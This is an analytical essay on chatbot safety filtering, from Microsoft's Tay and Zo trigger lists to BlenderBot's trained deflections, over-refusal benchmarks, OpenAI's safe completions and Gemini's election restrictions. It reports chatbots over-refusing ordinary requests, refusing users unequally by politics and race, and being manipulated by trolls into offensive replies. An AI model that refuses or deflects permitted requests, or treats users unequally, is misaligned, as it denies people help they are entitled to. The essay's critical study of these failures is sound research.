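The classifier trained on attacks did best because of its examples, which came from more than 5,000 conversations that the team paid people to hold. These people tried to get offensive replies and marked each reply as safe or unsafe. The classifier also looked at several earlier messages as well as the latest one. It had an advantage in the test because the 180 test conversations came from the same exercise, though it had not been trained on them. Even so, it was much better at stopping abuse and interrupted ordinary conversations less, which is encouraging. Adding topic avoidance to the classifier improved the result by about four replies out of 180.

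Xu and colleagues point out that a chatbot could easily get a perfect safety score by answering everything with "I don't know how to respond", but nobody would want to talk to it, so they measured engagingness as well as safety. A developer who counted only offensive replies would always have a reason to make the chatbot avoid another topic.

They also tested a word list on BlenderBot's own output, preventing it from composing any reply that contained a listed word. A safety classifier still flagged 9.1 percent of its replies to Reddit messages, compared with 10.0 percent before. With a different word list, the figure was 7.9 percent. BlenderBot could be offensive in ordinary words, as when the unfiltered version answered "They sure do" to a user who said that women belong in the home.

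### Writing the deflections into the training data

When a company publishes its model, anyone can run it without a separate filter. Xu and colleagues therefore tried to train the deflections into the chatbot itself, a method they call "baked-in" safety.

The team ran a safety classifier over BlenderBot's training conversations, and wherever it flagged the last message or the reply, they replaced the reply with a change of subject. For example, one conversation contained the message "I hate everyone. Acceptable?" and the reply "I accept that I hate you too." They replaced that reply with a suggestion to talk about Party City, a chain of shops. They kept the offensive messages in the data because a chatbot trained without them would not learn how to answer abuse, and BlenderBot often copied what users said. After training on many such examples, the chatbot could change the subject without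 a classifier to flag messages.

The best baked-in version gave acceptable replies in 78.3 percent of the test conversations, compared with 55 percent without filtering and 87.2 percent with a separate safety classifier.

Baked-in safety could also make the chatbot very evasive. One version changed the subject in response to 66 percent of messages from Reddit, and a version trained with baked-in safety from the start did so 97 percent of the time. A safety classifier used to clean Reddit data for another experiment removed only about 30 percent of the exchanges, so the chatbots had probably learned to deflect many messages that the classifier would have passed. They seem to have associated deflection with Reddit's rough tone in general, since both versions changed the subject less than 1 percent of the time in response to a collection of friendly conversations.

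### How a language model learns to refuse

Developers use a similar method to train large language models to refuse requests, usually in two stages. First, they train the model on example requests paired with the responses they want, including refusals of dangerous requests. Then the model answers many more requests, another program scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In traditional refusal training, a refusal scores well if the developers consider the request harmful and badly if they do not.

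Unlike a trigger list, the model processes the whole message and the conversation before it, so it can often recognise "w33d" without a separate entry, or distinguish a joke about shooting from a threat. But staff can't correct it by deleting a word from a list. If a language model avoided discussing bar mitzvahs, that behaviour would be spread across billions of numerical settings. Developers would usually have to train the model further to remove it, then check that they had not changed something else.

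Many companies combine trained refusals with separate classifiers. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) compared models on requests chosen because the models disagreed about them. Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus refused far more of the biology requests than other models, which the study attributes to the classifiers Anthropic runs alongside it. All the models refused more often on sensitive subjects, including politics and mental health. OpenAI's o3 tended to refuse outright, while Claude models usually gave some explanation. A user who gets an explanation can tell what went wrong and rephrase, which few of Zo's users could do after a canned response.

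### Measuring over-refusal

A language model can refuse a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one, a fault known as over-refusal. In 2023 Röttger and colleagues built XSTest, which checks for this by testing whether a model refuses safe prompts as well as unsafe ones that look similar, such as a question about killing a computer process and one about killing a person.

The same idea can show whether a model treats users differently. Quartz compared Zo's replies to two messages that differed in three words. Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Framing the Narrative*, did something similar on a much larger scale. They took questions from national election surveys in the United States, Britain and Australia and asked language models to answer on a five-point scale. Before each question they put a short description of the user, varying the person's politics, race, gender,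 age and education. Most of the twelve models refused less than 1 percent of the time, but five refused more often:

| Model | Refused overall | Most refused topic | User described as conservative | User described as liberal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.7% | Gaza, 59% | 34.6% | 21.2% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 17.9% | Abortion, 72% | 25.5% | 16.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 7.8% | Abortion, 23% | 13.5% | 3.1% |
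| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 5.4% | Abortion, 30% | little difference | little difference |
| GPT-6 Luna | 2.4% | Abortion, 17% | little difference | little difference |

These rates count refusals to give a rating, so they are not ordinary over-refusal rates. A company may reasonably prefer that its chatbot not take sides on abortion, and a model that declines to rate an abortion policy might still explain the arguments about it. Many of Gemini's answers discussed the issue without choosing a number, so the researchers could not use them, even though not all of them were refusals.

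A policy of neutrality does not explain why a model would refuse the same question more often when the user is conservative, or why refusal rates differ by race. Llama 3.1 8B refused 25 percent of the time for users described as mixed-race and 43 percent for those described as Indigenous. Asked about healthcare, it refused Indigenous users 25 percent of the time and white users 5.5 percent. Its successor, Llama 4 Scout, refused white users slightly more often than any other group. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues did not try to find the cause, but the change between the two models suggests it is not something as simple as a general tendency to refuse minority users.

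The study did not vary the user's religion, so we can't conclude from it whether a current model would refuse a Muslim user as Zo did. It does show that refusals can still be unfair when they come from training instead of a word list. A journalist could find Zo's likely trigger by removing a few words, but the researchers in this study needed thousands of prompts to find a tendency that no single user would have noticed.

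Claude Haiku's refusal rate also varied oddly by subject. It refused 72 percent of the questions about abortion but only 4.5 percent of those about Gaza and 2.5 percent of those about Ukraine. All three subjects are contentious, so a general rule against political opinions should have produced more similar rates. The model may have learned to avoid particular subjects, perhaps without Anthropic intending it.

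### Judging the answer instead of the request

In August 2025 OpenAI described a way of training models to look less at what a user seems to want and more at whether the answer would do harm. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) show the problem with relying on apparent intent, using two fireworks requests for the same technical details of how to ignite a charge from a distance. The first read like an engineering exercise, and o3 answered it in full. The second began "Tell me how to light a pyrogen at a distance", and o3 replied only that it couldn't help. Because the details were the same, o3 was wrong either to give them in the first case or to refuse them in the second, depending on whether they were dangerous.

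OpenAI's new method, "safe completion", gives the model three options. It can answer fully, answer in general terms without the dangerous details, or decline while explaining why and suggesting something else. During practice, one program scores how safe the answer is (*s*) and another how helpful it is (*h*), both from 0 to 1. The model's reward is the product:

reward = *h* × *s*

Suppose that a user asks for something that would be dangerous in full detail. These scores are invented:

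| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| "I can't help with that" | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| General advice and a safer alternative | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

Multiplying the scores means the model can't make up for a dangerous answer by being very helpful. A bare refusal also scores low. The scoring program counts useful alternatives and well-explained refusals as help, so the model can still score fairly well when it must decline the request.

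The user's intent still matters. If someone says they want to blow up a building, OpenAI's policy is to refuse them even general information that it would give to others. But someone who asks how car thieves work can get a broad overview of commonly known methods, whereas the older policy might have led to a refusal.

Yuan and colleagues tested safe completions on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users. They trained two otherwise matching models, one with refusals and one with safe completions. The safe-completion model gave safer answers to ambiguous requests and was about as safe on the rest. They also compared o3 with GPT-5, the first main OpenAI model to use the method. GPT-5 was safer by 9 percentage points on ambiguous requests and 10 on clearly malicious ones. Those two models differed in many other ways, so the matching pair is better evidence about the training method.

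The biggest gain in the matching pair was in helpfulness on malicious requests, which rose by more than one point on a scale from 1 to 4. Part of that gain comes from the scale itself, which gives a bare refusal the lowest mark. A model that declines politely and mentions a safety course will score higher even if the user finds it no more useful. More convincing are the opinions of outside reviewers, who compared pairs of answers to 2,000 prompts about illegal activity without knowing which model wrote which. In the matching pair, they judged 90 percent of the safe-completion model's answers safe, and 87 percent of the refusal model's. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53 percent of comparisons and the refusal model more helpful in 30 percent. OpenAI ran these tests on its own models, but the reviewers did not see its safety policy and used their own judgement.

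Not everyone wants to blur the line between answering and refusing. *ALTSTEER* (2026) proposes keeping the refusal while adding an explanation and constructive alternatives.

The prompts in OpenAI's tests were about crime, sex, hate speech and private information, so the results do not show how well the method handles ordinary conversations about religion or politics. In principle the method suits these conversations. If a user says they are bullied for being Muslim, a sympathetic answer is both safe and helpful, and the training gives a model no incentive to change the subject. Whether a model trained this way understands why an answer would be harmful is a separate question.

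### Gemini and elections

After Zo, Google also used blanket topic avoidance in Gemini, its main chatbot, during the 2024 elections. According to The Guardian's *Google’s AI Chatbot Gemini Restricts Election-Related Queries* (2024), the company announced the plan in December 2023 and attributed it to "an abundance of caution on such an important topic". TechCrunch reported that Gemini answered questions about parties, candidates or politicians with a preset message.

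The limits covered uncontroversial questions as well as controversial ones. Tech Monitor asked Gemini whether Joe Biden should win a second term and how to register to vote in the UK. Both times, Gemini said it was still learning how to answer and suggested Google Search. In July 2024, it refused to discuss the attempted assassination of Donald Trump, and a spokesperson told Fox Business that it was "responding as intended" (*Google AI chatbot refuses to answer questions about Trump assassination attempt*, 2024). Later in the campaign, Android Police's *Google is limiting what Gemini says about elections* found that it would not say which candidates were in a race.

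Google did not publish how it detected these questions. The identical replies suggest a filter outside the language model, since a model generating its own refusals would probably have varied the wording. Google's concern also differed from Microsoft's fear that Zo would voice an offensive opinion. Google admitted that Gemini could get facts wrong, which in an election might cause someone to lose their vote.

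By autumn 2026 Gemini was answering election questions again. Richardson (2026) announced in Google's *How we’re supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections* that the Gemini app would offer polling locations, registration deadlines and live results from official sources and the Associated Press. In late October, TheWrap's *Google's AI Mode Won't Say Who Won 2020 Election, but Gemini Will* (2026) reported that Gemini correctly named Biden as the winner in 2020, which it had refused to do in June 2024. Richardson does not mention the old limits, so it is unclear when Google lifted them or whether it still restricts some questions.

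Google's AI Mode, a chatbot built into its search engine, still avoided some of these questions. When TheWrap asked it the same thing, it referred them to the National Archives and the Federal Election Commission. Journalists at Ars Technica found that it deflected questions about some elections but not others, according to a summary in UA.News' *Google AI Mode in the US avoided answering about the 2020 election*. The affected elections differed from one user to the next, and repeating a question sometimes produced an answer. When a journalist connected through other countries, AI Mode named the winners. A simple trigger list would have treated the same question the same way each time. Google said it was looking into the matter, so this may have been a fault rather than a policy.

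Other companies have also moved towards answering. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) says that people who ask Claude about politics should get comprehensive, accurate and balanced responses. *AI Election Policy* (Prem and Kshirsagar, 2026) compares the main companies' policies and describes several arrangements with outside organisations for voting information and results, but does not test how well the policies work. *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (Bernard, 2026) notes that Anthropic adds a banner that links to a voting-information service and warns that Claude's answer may be out of date. This seems a good compromise, because the user gets an answer and an easy way to check it.

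People who rely on the answers alone still risk being misled. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports on a study of seven chatbots and search features, including Gemini and AI Mode. In October, 13.9 percent of their answers about how to vote were inaccurate or out of date, and 5.9 percent could have misled a voter. Claude and Microsoft's Copilot made three quarters of the clear errors across all questions. Anthropic objected that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because the researchers had partly used a connection meant for software developers. The researchers said they had found similar results on the ordinary website.

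Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that a company called Forum AI found at least one factual mistake in nearly 36 percent of election answers in May. The study in NPR's report found a clear factual error in only 5.1 percent of answers across all its questions. The two groups asked different questions and probably counted mistakes differently, so the true rate for a typical voter is uncertain.

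Chatbots' errors about elections make Google's caution in 2024 easier to defend than Zo's refusals. Gemini could send a voter to a search engine, but Zo had nowhere better to send a user who wanted to talk about being bullied. UA.News' *Nearly 40% of chatbot responses about elections contained errors* describes a later Forum AI test in which Gemini gave 3 November as the last day to apply for a postal ballot in Pennsylvania, a week after the real deadline. A voter who got the old canned response would have had to look up the date, and would probably have found the right one.

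## Whether avoiding a topic repairs the fault

Google's election filter could keep Gemini from giving a voter the wrong deadline, but it did not make Gemini's answers about deadlines any more accurate. Schlesinger and colleagues have a similar objection to the blocklists in chatbots like Zo, which they think hide racism without getting rid of it. Put together with the complaints of Zo's other critics, their objection becomes an argument in four steps:

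1. Whether a message does harm depends on what it says about whom, not on its subject.
2. A trigger list represents only the subject of a message, or its wording.
3. A trigger list therefore can't separate harmful messages from harmless ones on the same subject, and can't recognise harm in words it doesn't contain.
4. If the list keeps a chatbot out of the news, people may think its makers have repaired it.

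### Harm and subject

Talk about race includes history lessons, family stories and a parent's explanation of prejudice to a child. Schlesinger and colleagues point out that racist talk is only one part of it. They quote the writer Gloria Naylor, who recalled Black adults in her grandmother's living room using the worst anti-Black slur among themselves. She thought they had removed the word's contempt and made it a name for themselves in all their variety.

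Naylor's example supports the first step but shows it is too narrow. Harm depends on who is speaking, who is listening, and what the message says about whom. It can also depend on what a reply leaves out. Brinkman and Grudin describe a chatbot that gave an accurate, detailed account of Hitler's *Mein Kampf* without mentioning that his claims were false. A historian could use that summary safely, but Brinkman and Grudin point out that a neo-Nazi could comfortably hand it to a student. A later answer to the same request ended with a warning, perhaps because the company had added a safeguard.

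For a few subjects the first step is wrong. Working instructions for making a nerve agent are dangerous whoever asks for them, and a chatbot that refuses to discuss the synthesis at all loses very little. But the first step is right about the subjects that got Zo criticised, such as politics and religion, because people mostly mention them for ordinary reasons.

### What a list can tell apart

The third step follows from the second by simple logic. Let T(m) stand for the set of triggers in a message m. A filter that looks at nothing else has to obey this rule:

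if T(m₁) = T(m₂), the filter treats m₁ and m₂ alike

Suppose the list contains "Muslims" and "violent". One user writes "Muslims are violent", and another writes "Kids at school keep saying Muslims are violent and I'm sick of it". Both messages contain both words, so the filter must either block the complaint or let the insult through. Adding words to the list won't help unless one of them appears in only one of the messages.

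This limit applies to a bare list, but Zo also had parsers. According to Brinkman and Grudin, users of 4chan discovered that Zo even checked messages backwards for bad intent. A parser that detected the words "kids at school keep saying" could separate the complaint from the insult. A safety classifier uses many more features of a message, so it will confuse fewer pairs. The second step is therefore true of the trigger list but not of Zo's whole filter, and "can't" in the third step is too strong for Zo as a whole. Still, the parsers evidently did not help the user who told Zo about being bullied for being Muslim.

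The claim about unlisted words is better supported. Zo's remark that the Quran was "very violent" contained no abusive word and misspelled the book's name. "Choctaw" is a respectful word, but Schlesinger and colleagues found it insulting as Zo's opinion of a band. Staff could have added a trigger after either reply, but only because a person had already recognised what was wrong with it. The list would have contained the trigger but not the reason the reply was wrong, so it would not have caught a later insult worded differently.

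### Which fault needed repair

Tay had at least two faults and probably more, so whether avoiding topics repaired "the fault" depends on which one we mean. One was the repeat command, which let users dictate any post. Microsoft could repair that completely by removing the command, and neither the engineers nor the program needed a theory of why racism is wrong.

Offensive material in the store of replies was a different fault. Zo's team partly repaired it by pruning the index. Once a reply is deleted, Zo can't give it, whatever the user asks.

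Avoiding topics did not repair the fault, which was in how the program chose its replies. Zo apparently had no reliable check on what a retrieved answer would mean to the user in that conversation. A trigger in a message stopped Zo from retrieving an answer, but when there was no trigger, as with the question about healthcare, Zo chose its reply as before.

Schlesinger and colleagues give an example from outside chatbots of how a pattern can survive when a program's makers leave out the obvious word. Amazon once offered one-day delivery almost exclusively in white neighbourhoods of several large American cities. The company said that its algorithm, which chose postal districts with many subscribers, did not use race. The program could still produce a racial pattern because the postal districts carried much of the same information.

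The fourth step is about what people believe, so logic can't settle it. The Hustle's *Why, though?* describes Zo as Microsoft's attempt to correct its mistakes with Tay, and says that Zo refused to discuss anything even remotely political. That overstates the filter's reach, since Zo answered the question about healthcare. But at least some outsiders saw that Zo had not fixed the fault. *Chatbots to ChatGPT in a Cybersecurity Space* (2023), a survey of attacks on chatbots, reports that Zo did well in everyday conversation but made offensive comments about politics and religion.

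### Three tests of understanding

Critics often say that a program like Zo did not understand why its words were harmful. We can assess this more easily by asking what a program that understood would be able to do than by treating understanding as something private inside the program.

To measure whether the filter recognises harm in new wording, testers could stop all changes to it and then ask people to write insults that contain no listed word, along with harmless messages in a similar style. Without the harmless messages, a filter that blocked everything unfamiliar would get a perfect score. A filter that only matched listed words would catch none of the insults. Zo's parsers might have caught a few, but the team's constant additions suggest that a person usually had to add new wording to the filter.

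A bare list of trigger words cannot distinguish a quoted slur from an attack. "He called me a ___ on the bus" and "You're a ___" can contain the same slur, though the first speaker is reporting abuse and the second is committing it. Given 100 such pairs, where the slur is the only trigger in either message, the list would treat both messages in each pair alike. Whether or not it included the slur, it would classify exactly 100 of the 200 messages correctly, which is no better than chance. Zo could have done better only if its parsers detected signs of reported speech. Nobody has published such a test of Zo, but its reply about bullying makes a good score unlikely.

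One test is whether the reason a chatbot gives for a judgement predicts its further judgements. If its stated reason for objecting to "Muslims are violent" is that the sentence insults people for their religion, it should also object to the same sentence about Christians, but not to a newspaper report that somebody said it. Testers can write down what the stated reason implies for 50 new messages, then check how often the chatbot's verdicts match.

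Zo's canned response about the awful things people say when they talk politics did give a reason of sorts for avoiding the topic. The reason is quite sensible, but it doesn't predict Zo's behavior, because Zo didn't avoid an argument about healthcare in 2017.

A program could pass one of these tests and fail another. A good classifier might separate quotations from attacks without being able to produce any explanation, while a large language model might produce an excellent explanation that has little to do with its classifications. The first two tests matter most for a company that wants to protect users. The third helps staff predict how the program will behave on messages they haven't tried.

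### Yampolskiy and the badly brought-up chatbot

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, thought Tay's failure was to be expected. In TechRepublic's *Why Microsoft's Tay AI bot went wrong*, he said that a system built to learn from its users will reflect their behaviour, so developers have to "explicitly teach a system about what is not appropriate, like we do with children". He compared a program that learns from bad examples to a human raised by wolves, and recalled that IBM's Watson started swearing after learning from Urban Dictionary, a slang website.

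His explanation assumes that Tay learned its offensive language from users, which may be true of some posts but is doubtful for the best-documented ones. If a command makes a program repeat any text, teaching it decency won't help unless what it learns also applies to the repeated text.

Yampolskiy's advice is more useful for the other replies, although it doesn't specify what counts as teaching. Zo's staff told the program explicitly what was inappropriate more than 100,000 times, but each entry on a trigger list covers only the messages that match it. A child who learns not to mock one classmate's religion can usually work out that mocking another's is wrong too. If teaching requires that kind of generalisation, the list doesn't count as teaching.

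Brinkman and Grudin point out another difference between Zo and children. We forgive a child who innocently repeats a vulgar word and explain why it was wrong, but the public would not forgive Zo for repeating something offensive that users had tried to teach it. Microsoft therefore could not let Zo learn manners by making mistakes in public, even if the technology had allowed it. This is a good reason to use a filter while developers look for something better.

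Another expert in the same article, Louis Rosenberg of Unanimous AI, compared Tay to a parrot that picks up bad words in a seedy bar without knowing what they mean. The bar's owner could protect customers by moving the parrot to a back room, but it would still swear at anyone who went in.

Yampolskiy also predicted that the problem "will continue to happen". Zo's remark about the Quran fits this prediction, but almost any offensive reply from a later chatbot would too, so the remark gives little support to his explanation.

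### Bishop and the Chinese room

Liu (2017), in *The Accountability of AI*, wrote that Tay's algorithm could recognise patterns but could not give Tay "an epistemology". The word normally means the theory of knowledge, but Liu seems to have meant knowledge of the world, since Liu explained that Tay could tell nouns from verbs but did not know who Hitler was. Liu proposed that designers encode values and ethics in such systems.

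In *Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning wont fix it* (2020), J. Mark Bishop, a computer scientist at Goldsmiths, University of London, quotes Liu's diagnosis but has much less hope of a remedy. He argues that no computer program can understand anything, however it is designed. Chatbots like Tay will improve, he writes, but without genuine understanding they will always be liable to the kind of behaviour that got Tay taken offline.

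One of his main arguments is the Chinese room, a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. Searle imagines himself locked in a room with piles of Chinese symbols and a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He follows the rules for matching one shape with another and passes symbols back. The rules are so good that his answers look like those of a native speaker, but he doesn't understand a word of Chinese. A computer running a program also just follows rules about symbols, so Searle concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding.

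A well-known objection, the systems reply, is that Searle is only part of the system. He doesn't understand Chinese, but the whole room, with its rule book and piles of symbols, does. Bishop answers with the example of a joke told in Chinese. Searle may pass out a suitable response, but he won't find the joke funny, though he would if he heard it in English. Supporters of the systems reply can say that Bishop is again looking for understanding in Searle instead of in the room. Philosophers have argued over the Chinese room for decades, and what happened to Tay and Zo is unlikely to settle the debate.

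Bishop's prediction that chatbots will keep misbehaving does not follow from Searle's Chinese room argument. In the thought experiment, the room answers as well as a native speaker without any understanding, so it could also handle a question about the Holocaust as well as a native speaker would. If such a room is possible, a program can behave well without understanding in Bishop's sense. To support his prediction, Bishop needs the further claim that real programs can't get close to the room's performance.

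Bishop offers evidence for this claim. Apple's assistant Siri accepted a user's request to add "a litre of books" to a shopping list. Researchers altered the surface of a toy turtle so that an image-recognition program classified it as a rifle from every angle they tested, although people could still see that it was a turtle. These are good examples of programs that relied on the wrong features, as Zo's filter did with the word "Muslim". But they are faults in particular systems that better systems could avoid, so they don't show that every future program will have similar faults.

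Understanding harm is not enough for good behaviour either. The people on 4chan who tried to make Zo praise Hitler knew who he was and why the praise would hurt people, and they tried largely for that reason. A chatbot's designers therefore have to make it avoid harm as well as recognise it.

Bishop concedes that a machine can do many jobs without deep understanding. He thinks understanding matters when people hold open-ended conversations with a machine, which is what Microsoft built Zo for. He may be right that such conversations are the hardest case. But his argument applies equally to a crude word list and an excellent classifier, since neither understands anything in his sense. Unlike the three tests, it can't help a company choose between them.

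### What refusal training changes

Large language models should do far better than Zo on the tests about new wording and quoted slurs, because they process the whole message. Better results would not show what refusal training contributes. Training might improve a model's ability to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, or the model might already have learned the distinction from ordinary text, and training might mainly change how it responds.

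Companies had set up their chatbots to insist that they were not human and had no feelings or opinions. In 2023, Brinkman and Grudin asked one what colour of hair it would like if it had any. It chose a deep black to contrast with its "pale skin and blue eyes", and said it would be proud of it. The disclaimers had changed how such chatbots answered direct questions about themselves, but this one could still describe itself as if it had a body and personal tastes. This is only one answer, and the question invited the chatbot to imagine something. In July 2023 another chatbot, in a stricter mode, replied that as a search engine it had no hair.

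Experiments described earlier suggest that training can teach models to refuse in response to the wrong cues. BlenderBot's trained deflections probably depended on a rough tone, and some models' refusals in the election surveys depended partly on the user's politics. OpenAI's o3 must have reacted to how each of the two fireworks requests sounded, but the company chose that pair to illustrate a problem, so we can't infer from it how often this happened.

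All this evidence comes from models' outputs, and a model might represent the harm of a request correctly but refuse for another reason. Researchers can investigate this by giving a model harmful and harmless requests and recording the numbers it computes internally as it processes each one. They would then train a small classifier, called a probe, to sort the requests using only those numbers, and do this for the same model before and after refusal training.

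If the probe did equally well before and after training, the model could already distinguish the requests, and training mostly connected that distinction to a refusal. If the probe did much better after training, training probably changed what the model represents. The requests would have to come in pairs with similar vocabulary, or the probe might just detect alarming words. A probe can also pick up information that the model never uses, so researchers would have to alter the numbers the probe relies on and see whether the model's refusals change.

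OpenAI compared safe completions with ordinary refusal training but scored only the models' answers, so the comparison doesn't settle whether avoiding a topic repairs the fault. The safe-completion model's improvement could have come from a better grasp of harm or from better habits in answering.

### The case for filtering anyway

Even a filter that can't interpret language can prevent a known harm. If a trigger on "Holocaust" stops a chatbot from denying that the Holocaust happened, survivors and their families don't have to read the denial, and they benefit as much as they would from a more sophisticated filter.

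Other chatbot makers considered a filter the minimum precaution. Schlesinger and colleagues report that people who built Twitter bots could hardly believe Microsoft had apparently released Tay without a blocklist, though Tay did have some filters.

Microsoft also had to stop abuse before anyone had solved the problem of language. Schlesinger and colleagues made proposals in 2018 but could not point to a chatbot that handled conversations about race well. A company that wanted to run a general chatbot at that time had to use imperfect filters, though it could instead have built one with a narrower purpose or waited.

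Schlesinger and colleagues argue that designers should not expect a chatbot to talk about any subject, in any context, with anyone, because no human could. This also helps to defend Zo, since people decline subjects too. The defence works when someone wants Zo's opinion of a senator, but not for the user who was being bullied, because a person who never discusses religion can still say they are sorry to hear about the bullying.

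How good a filter has to be depends on what happens when it fails. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity*, write that cybersecurity aims to reduce the number of successful attacks, while AI safety aims to let none succeed. They think the second aim is unachievable, because every security system eventually fails. They worry most about a future superintelligent system, where one failure might be catastrophic. They consider the failures of narrow systems only moderately serious, like ordinary security failures. Zo was a narrow system. An offensive reply could hurt someone and embarrass Microsoft, but the team could remove it and carry on, so a filter that let through one attack in a hundred would still have been worth having.

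Zo's team does not seem to have confused avoiding topics with repairing the fault. Brinkman and Grudin write that the team knew a serious problem would come sooner rather than later, and staff monitored conversations from Zo's public release. The team would not have had Zo watched day and night if it thought the fault was fixed. Brinkman and Grudin also expect Microsoft's later work on filters for Bing Chat, a chatbot built on a large language model, to continue more or less indefinitely. So the fourth step of the argument may describe some outsiders, but the evidence is against it describing the people who ran Zo.

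### What Zo's longer life proves

Tay lasted sixteen hours and Zo more than two years, but the difference is poor evidence that avoiding topics made Zo behave better. How long a chatbot stays online also depends on who sees its bad replies and how much embarrassment the company will accept. Microsoft left Zo running even after the press reported its remark about the Quran.

Microsoft also changed the platform, the monitoring and probably the repeat command at about the same time as it extended the filter. It also seems to have decided not to let users change Zo's replies directly, which may have mattered if Schlesinger and colleagues are right that Tay kept adding its users' conversations to its main database. Any of these changes could have kept Zo online longer, even without topic blocking.

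XiaoIce's long run doesn't separate the causes either. Its designers, whom Bishop quotes, had carefully cleaned its databases and used handwritten replies to avoid offensive ones. XiaoIce also ran in another country with a different public.

To find out what topic avoidance contributed, Microsoft would have needed to run several versions of Zo at once, on the same platform, and assign users to them at random. Even a comparison of just two safeguards needs four versions. The figures below are invented, and give the number of offensive replies to 10,000 hostile messages:

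| | Store of replies not pruned | Store of replies pruned |
|---|---|---|
| **No topic avoidance** | 100 | 40 |
| **Topic avoidance** | 30 | 12 |

Pruning the store and avoiding topics together reduced offensive replies by 88 percent, but the full table shows that pruning alone would have reduced them by 60 percent. Somebody who compared only the first and last versions might credit the whole reduction to topic avoidance. Topic avoidance reduces offensive replies by 70 percent whether or not the team prunes the store, but after pruning it prevents only 28 offensive replies instead of 70. Comparing the real Tay and Zo is harder still, because Microsoft changed more than two things and nobody has published a comparable count for either chatbot.

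Judges would have to read each reply together with the user's message, without knowing which version of the chatbot wrote it, and count both the offensive replies and the harmless messages that were deflected. To measure the effect of the platform, Microsoft could let some copies of the chatbot post in public and keep others in private chats.

Microsoft could have done part of this more easily by running old messages from Zo's logs through each version. That would show which replies each safeguard stopped, but not how trolls would have reacted, and Zo's trolls changed their approach whenever they were blocked. A live test would show their reactions, but it would expose ordinary users to an unfiltered chatbot. Using paid testers, like those who tried to provoke BlenderBot, would avoid that problem, but they would probably give up sooner than people on 4chan who were doing it for fun.
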